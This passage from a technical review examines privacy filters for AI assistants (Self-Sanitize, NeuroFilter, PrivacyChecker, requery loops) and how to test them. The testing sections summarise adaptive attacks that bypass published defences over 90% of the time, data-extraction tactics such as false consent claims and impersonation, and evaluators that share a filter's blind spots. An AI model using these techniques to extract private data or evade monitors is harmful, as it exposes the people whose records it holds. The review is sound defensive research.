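| Repeating private examples from the prompt (similarity score out of 100) | 48.3 | 7.9 |
| Naming a commenter's personal attributes | 45.0% | 3.0% |
| Recovering private details from an earlier conversation | 28.8% | 1.7% |

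Self-Sanitize hardly affected ordinary answers. A general conversation score fell from 7.05 to 7.04 out of 10, and the method added about 2% overhead in generation and 8% in response time. Self-Defend, an older method that uses a second copy of the model to review the conversation, gave almost as much protection, but it reduced the score for using examples to answer legitimate questions from 43.4 to 18.4, compared with 42.0 for Self-Sanitize.

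In the test reported in the table's second row, the model had to infer a fact, such as where a commenter lived, and then state it. Self-Sanitize stopped the statement. The study didn't test replies that let the reader infer the fact from clues, such as an email saying that Daniel will answer between appointments, so the result doesn't show that Self-Sanitize prevents inferential leakage.

The classifier was right about 97% of the time and usually reacted within ten tokens, but the main results don't separate misses from false alarms, which matters when leaks are rare. If only 1% of answers leaked, and the classifier caught 97% of leaks but wrongly flagged 3% of harmless answers, about three-quarters of its interruptions would be false alarms. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how well the classifier would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

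### Detecting the attacker's intent

NeuroFilter, the design that Das and Fioretto propose, also reads activations, but it acts before the model writes anything. It checks requests instead of drafts. The researchers collected a model's activations for requests that sought forbidden information and for harmless ones, then trained a simple classifier to separate the two. The result is a set of weights w, and the filter refuses a request if

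w · a ≥ τ

where a is the list of activations after the model has read the request.

An attacker can spread the attempt over several turns, so a second version measures how far the conversation has moved:

drift after t turns = Σ w · (aⱼ − aⱼ₋₁) = w · (aₜ − a₀)

where the sum runs over the turns j from 1 to t. The intermediate terms cancel, so the drift depends only on where the conversation began and where it is now. A series of mild questions can therefore add up to a refusal.

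In single-question tests with a small Qwen model, NeuroFilter flagged every attack and no harmless request. It also detected attacks that asked for the answer in a simple letter-shifting code, which would hide the secret from a string match on the output. In the main multi-turn test, it caught every attack within three turns. Llama Guard 4, a general safety filter, missed 65% of the multi-turn attacks.

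Das and Fioretto report a false alarm rate of 0.05% for that test, but it covered only about 40 conversations, too few to measure such a low rate. If half of them were harmless, one false alarm would make the rate 5%.

The researchers also tested attack methods that were not in the filter's training data. On one model, the filter needed up to seven turns to flag all of them at its original threshold. With a lower threshold, it caught two of the three new methods within five turns, but it also raised one false alarm that lasted for several turns. On harmful requests split into innocent-looking questions, its accuracy was above 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. Those requests concerned subjects such as crime and hate speech, so the result is only indirect evidence of how the filter would handle a client who asks separately about Daniel's calendar, travel and workload.

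NeuroFilter is much faster than the firewalls because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. It adds about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with 2.8 seconds for the firewalls. But an operator needs access to the activations, which commercial services generally don't provide, and must train a classifier for each privacy constraint. The classifier weights for the insurance task had almost nothing in common with those for a scheduling task, and a classifier trained on general harmful requests never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance attacks. Fine-tuning the model also made existing classifiers less reliable. A mailbox receives new confidential information every week, and a classifier trained to recognise questions about health would not protect news of redundancies.

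A filter for hostile requests also can't catch accidental leaks when everyone is honest. NeuroFilter's refusals may still depend on the secret, because it reads the activations of a model that has the private records in its context. The study didn't test whether those records affect which requests NeuroFilter refuses.

### Changing the requery loop

A loop can start each revision in a fresh context, without the earlier drafts, objections and mailbox searches. This prevents old text from carrying the secret into the new draft, and makes it harder for the rewriter to adapt gradually to what the filter accepts. The filter can also start fresh. Pan and colleagues found that a judge without the earlier exchange stayed closer to human scores, which supports a fresh filter but doesn't measure privacy. The benefit for the rewriter is still theoretical. Self-Sanitize repairs answers within the original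 conversation and still leaked little, so a shared context does not always cause a leak. No study has compared fresh and shared contexts with everything else held equal.

A rewriter that never sees the source records can't add facts from them. Cai and colleagues' local rewriter works this way, but they measured it together with its release contract. In the older meeting-summary tests by Li, Sun and colleagues, removing the transcript reduced leaks in some conditions and increased them in others.

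Gupta and colleagues come closer to isolating the rewriter's task. On their PiSAs benchmark, a small model called Privasis-Cleaner edited an assistant's text before the next part of the system received it. When the main assistant had no privacy instruction, 10.3% of inappropriate facts got through if the cleaner had a list of exactly what to remove or generalise, 17.7% if it had a one-sentence task description, and 21.8% if it had general rules for the task. A rewriter without the records therefore depends heavily on its instructions, but a detailed list gives it the secrets that the design was meant to keep from it.

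A small retry budget gives a leaking draft fewer chances to get past the filter. The invented rates from the earlier retry calculation give an idea of the best number of retries. In that calculation, 10% of drafts violate the constraint under an ordinary request and 90% under a strategic one.

| Drafts allowed | Ordinary request: harmless email | Ordinary request: leak | Strategic request: harmless email | Strategic request: leak |
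|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 88.2% | 0.50% | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| Two | 98.2% | 0.56% | 18.2% | 8.4% |
| Three | 99.3% | 0.56% | 25.4% | 11.7% |

Honest clients get almost all the benefit of retrying from the first retry. A second retry helps only about 1% more of them and raises the leak rate for strategic requests by another 3.3 percentage points. At these rates, one retry is a sensible maximum, and allowing no retries is better if a leak would be very harmful. Stroebl and colleagues measured a similar limit for programs that had to pass tests, but the case for allowing few retries in privacy filters still rests on calculation.

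Failing closed, by definition, prevents the system from releasing its last draft just because the retries have run out, but its total effect on privacy is unmeasured. All of Cai and colleagues' versions with a filter failed closed, so they can't be compared with one that didn't. Asking the user, as AirGapAgent does, could avoid a suspicious silence because the manager could write a short reply herself, although a delay might still be noticeable.

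### Filters between several users' assistants

In PiSAs, Gupta and colleagues also compared one assistant that held a whole team's records with two arrangements in which each employee had a separate assistant. They put PrivacyChecker between an assistant's text and its recipient. The figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol with a strong privacy instruction.

| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts shared: no filter | Inappropriate facts shared: PrivacyChecker | Necessary facts kept: no filter | Necessary facts kept: PrivacyChecker |
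|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared assistant | 24.8% | 6.2% | 97.0% | 77.9% |
| Separate assistants with a coordinator | 16.1% | 13.2% | 58.9% | 51.4% |
| Separate assistants in direct contact | 9.2% | 8.4% | 53.9% | 45.1% |

The large improvement in the first row is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, the same arrangement without a filter shared 6.5% of inappropriate facts and kept 81.4% of necessary ones. Compared with those figures, PrivacyChecker prevented almost no leaks and lost some necessary facts. The filtered tests also used only a sample of the scenarios. In the other two arrangements, the filter reduced leaks slightly but clearly lowered the share of necessary facts kept.

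Separating the records reduced inappropriate sharing more than giving separate assistants the filter did, but it made necessary facts much harder to collect. With separate assistants and PrivacyChecker, 88% to 92% of runs still leaked something, showed a fact to the wrong employee or missed a necessary fact. Adding a shared memory to the private ones helped assistants in direct contact find information, but the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong employee rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instruction.

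*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) reports less leakage when information is checked against the whole task before it passes between agents. Attacker-controlled agents received an average of 0.99 inappropriate items, compared with 2.90 without protection and 1.58 with a check that considered only local history. Another version of the method kept 84.4% to 98.8% of the unprotected system's task performance.

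### Coverage and cost

According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, few evaluations cover more than two or three of the properties that matter. The table below has many gaps for the same reason. "Untested" means that a design's tests did not measure that kind of leakage or did not separate it from other kinds. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

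| Design | Verbatim | Paraphrased | Inferential | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching of known secrets | No full secret leaked under long attack | Little protection | Little protection | Untested for combined clues |
| AirGapAgent | 87–97% of private fields protected under attack | Untested | Untested | 67.3% of attacks succeeded against an adapted version |
| Self-Sanitize | Recovery of earlier details fell from 28.8% to 1.7% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
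| NeuroFilter | Flagged all single-question attacks | Untested | Untested | Flagged all attacks in the main test within three turns |
| PrivacyChecker | GPT-4o leaks fell from 33.1% to 8.3%, all kinds together | Included in the same figure | Untested | Untested |
| Local rewriter with a contract, then a filter | Strategic leaks fell from 28.2% to 18.8%, all kinds together | Included in the same figure | Strong implication included in the same figure | Untested |
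| Rewriting against a simulated reader (AURA) | Untested | Untested | 4 of 53 speakers identified by GPT-5.1, compared with 26 after masking | Untested |
| Filter that estimates what the questioner knows | Untested | Untested | Untested | 89–97% of sensitive attempts failed |
| Randomised response | Untested | Untested | Limit proved under strict assumptions | Limit proved under strict assumptions |
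| Learned rejection messages | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested for privacy |
| Fresh context, small retry budget, failing closed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

These protections leave honest users with refused tasks, vaguer answers and delays. With Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent withheld about one in nine facts that an honest outsider needed, while the ordinary assistant withheld about one in ninety. A client who is told that testing will finish "in the spring" instead of on 14 March can't plan a product launch around that answer. Strict defences can also make an assistant invent details to replace the missing information, which *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) describes as unacceptable in production. Each retry delays the reply a little, and referring a doubtful request to the manager can take hours if she is in a meeting.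 If she has to approve too many emails, she may start approving them without reading them.

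## How to test a filter-and-requery system

To measure how many leaks the retries cause, a tester has to run the same requests through three systems: one with no filter, one that blocks at the first rejection, and one that requeries. Cai and colleagues couldn't measure this in their test on 149 emails because none of their systems blocked at the first rejection.

### The same first drafts in three systems

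All three systems should start from the same first drafts. A model given the same request twice writes two different emails, and this random variation could hide the effect of the loop. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by reusing saved drafts when they compared rewriter instructions. A tester can do the same for the whole loop by saving each first draft with the filter's verdict, then releasing it, blocking it or sending it for revision.

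An evaluator separate from the filter then labels every draft, including those the client never sees. The numbers below are invented and assume 1,000 strategic requests about Daniel and a loop that allows one revision.

| Drafts | Leaking | Leaks caught by the filter | Leaks missed | Harmless | Harmless but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 first drafts | 400 | 340 | 60 | 600 | 30 |
| 370 revised drafts | 120 | 70 | 50 | 250 | 10 |

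| System | Client gets a leaking email | Client gets a harmless email | Client gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Block at the first rejection | 60 | 570 | 370 |
| Requery once | 110 | 810 | 80 |

Compared with no filter, the loop prevents 290 leaks. Compared with blocking, it causes 50 more leaks and delivers 240 more harmless emails. The labels on the drafts show that the rewriter produced a leak in 32% of its revisions and that the filter missed 42% of those leaks, compared with 15% of the leaks in first drafts. Totals alone can't separate these two causes of the extra leaks. For Cai and colleagues' ordinary loop, the totals allowed only a rough estimate of the miss rate.

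The tester should also check where the 50 extra leaks came from. Perhaps the filter had correctly rejected the first draft in 46 cases, and in the other four it had rejected a harmless email and the rewriter added the secret. Labelling each private fact separately shows whether a revision kept the original disclosure in a subtler form or replaced it with a new one. Adding a fourth system that writes a new draft without seeing the rejection message would show how much of the effect comes from the feedback and how much from trying again.

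The requests need to vary too. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) inserted invented personal details into legal and medical documents and asked 24 models for them in six ways. On average, the models leaked the details in 93.9% of requests to paraphrase a document and 14.9% of requests worded as database queries. GPT-5 mini leaked them in 93.4% of the paraphrase requests and none of the database queries, so its average across all requests would be a poor estimate of its leak rate for either type.

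Inferential leaks need a different comparison. Each task in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has two items that the user might withdraw, so a tester can check whether a reply reveals which one was withdrawn. A tester could likewise prepare two versions of the manager's mailbox, one in which Daniel is having chemotherapy and one in which he is on a six-week course. If a reader who sees only what the client receives can identify the version more than half the time, the system is leaking information. This method also detects leaks caused by what a reply omits, and testers don't have to decide what counts as a strong implication.

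### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed list of attacks mostly measures how well a system resists attacks its designers already knew about. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The defences were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content or outsiders from planting instructions, so the study did not measure leaks of private facts.

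The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first follows the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. The second trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. The third repeatedly alters the most successful attempts. The fourth uses human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. Each attack learns from earlier attempts, and the researchers chose the one they expected to work best against each defence.

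| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Instructions to the model | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
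| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, and fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the first row. These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

The detectors are the closest to a privacy filter. The automated attacker saw each detector's verdicts and confidence scores, neither of which the manager's client would see. A tester could run two attackers, one that sees every verdict and one that sees only what a real client would. The first gives a cautious estimate of the system's security, and the difference between their success rates shows how much the system depends on hiding its verdicts. People should also attack the system, because on a subset of the cases the automated search succeeded 69%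 of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

Other studies also found large gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. Man and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded 0.1% to 0.2% of the time against two unguarded agents, while adaptive attacks succeeded 66% to 74% of the time, though on a different benchmark that allowed five attempts. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) began with five situations in which direct requests for private data rarely worked. An automated search then found that false claims of consent and invented urgency were far more effective, and later that the attacker could impersonate the person whose data it wanted.

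A test also has to run for enough rounds. One of the instruction-based defences that Deep and colleagues tested had leaked only a fragment of its instructions after 25 rounds, but had leaked nearly everything by round 277.

### Who decides what counts as a leak

SSP-Bench shows how much the choice of evaluator can matter. Deniz and colleagues first counted a response as a leak if it repeated a planted detail word for word. They then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, judge the same responses and count paraphrases and clues as well. The two methods labeled 94.3% of responses the same way and the other 5,305 differently.

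| Model tested | Leak rate by string match | Leak rate by model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.4% | 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.9% | 60.0% |
| Average of 24 models | 66.6% | 64.8% |

The averages are close because the disagreements partly cancel out. Claude Haiku 4.5 often reformatted the details, for example by adding dashes to a phone number, and the string match missed them. Some Qwen models named people in their visible reasoning but used placeholders in the final answer. The string match counted this as a leak, but the judge did not. It is a leak only if the recipient sees the reasoning, so an evaluator should score exactly the text the recipient gets.

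Agreement between two automatic methods doesn't prove that either is correct. In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 125,000 responses to attacks that asked for personal information, and found that automatic evaluators often disagreed about them. Some counted only explicit disclosures, while others also counted advice on how to find the information. One evaluator reported a tax number, 123456789, in an encoded reply, but an ordinary decoding program showed that the reply said "Aladdin:open sesame".

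PrivacyEvalClaw is an AI agent that can investigate a response before judging it. It has 33 tools, including decoders, detectors for personal data, other evaluators, and a tool for examining their disagreements. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 350 responses. Cohen's κ corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

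| Evaluator | Agreement with human labels | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 12 safety classifiers | 50.7% | −0.02 |
| Best safety classifier | 69.2% | 0.34 |
| Majority of five language-model judges | 70.4% | 0.34 |
| Best language-model judge | 80.3% | 0.60 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | 0.63 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.4% | 0.71 |

People had labelled 218 of the responses as disclosures, so an evaluator that always answered "disclosure" would have agreed with them 62.3% of the time. A majority vote among the safety classifiers agreed with them less often than that, so voting among weak evaluators is a poor substitute for finding a good one.

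With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent beat the best single judge by only about three responses and cost about 2.6 cents per response, roughly 15 times as much as the model alone. The larger gain with Qwen3.6-Plus may come mostly from the stronger model, since the comparison with human labels didn't include either model without the tools. A tester could save money by using the agent only when cheaper evaluators disagree.

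Nakka and colleagues' evaluators had to work without a list of the private facts. Testing a privacy filter should be easier, because the tester plants those facts and can give the evaluator a list of them.

### When the evaluator shares the filter's blind spots

If the filter and the evaluator are the same model, the evaluator will tend to miss the same leaks as the filter. In the invented example, suppose the evaluator detects every leak that the filter caught but misses 60% of the others. It would count 364 leaks without a filter and 44 with the loop, so the loop would seem to prevent 88% of leaks when it really prevents 72.5%. An evaluator that always agreed with the filter would count no leaks from the loop.

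Using a different company's model may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, although the difference was nearly seven points in a larger set of models. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors between language models and another kind of automatic judge.

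An evaluator can also overrate a rewriter that resembles it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. In SSP-Bench, gpt-oss-120b judged its own responses and found fewer leaks than the string match did. But it was about equally lenient with several Qwen models, so this isn't clear evidence that it favoured its own responses.

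*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty about the questions. That weakens the case that models favour their own work, but a privacy test is still at risk because a judge that can't recognise a subtle clue will miss it whoever wrote the email.

An evaluator's errors can also differ between the systems in a test. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two automatic judges on more than five million outputs and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks. Revised emails may read differently from first drafts, which might lead an evaluator to judge them more leniently. People should therefore label a sample from each system without knowing which system produced it. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because an attack can fool the evaluator as well as the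 defence.

### How much zero leaks can prove

A test that finds no leaks still leaves room for a small leak rate. If each trial leaks with probability p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A tester therefore needs 300 trials without a leak to show that the leak rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Deep and colleagues found no leaks in 15,000 attacks, which would put the rate below 0.02%. At a rate of 0.02%, an assistant facing 5,000 similar attacks would still have a 63% chance of leaking at least once.

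The formula requires independent trials, but Deep and colleagues' attacker built new attacks from old ones. If one approach was hopeless, hundreds of variations on it added little evidence. The most cautious choice is to count each of the six long runs as a single trial. Six runs without a leak would be plausible even if an attacker could succeed in 39% of such runs. For the same reason, a 20-question conversation should count as one trial in this calculation, even if the tester also reports leaks per turn.

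The limit also covers only leaks that the evaluator can detect. Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects, and the guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. If an evaluator recognises only a share s of leaks, the limit becomes 3/(sn). If it recognises one leak in five, 15,000 independent trials without a detected leak would show only that the leak rate is below 0.1%.

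The limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A filter that stopped 15,000 requests in English could still fail on one in French.
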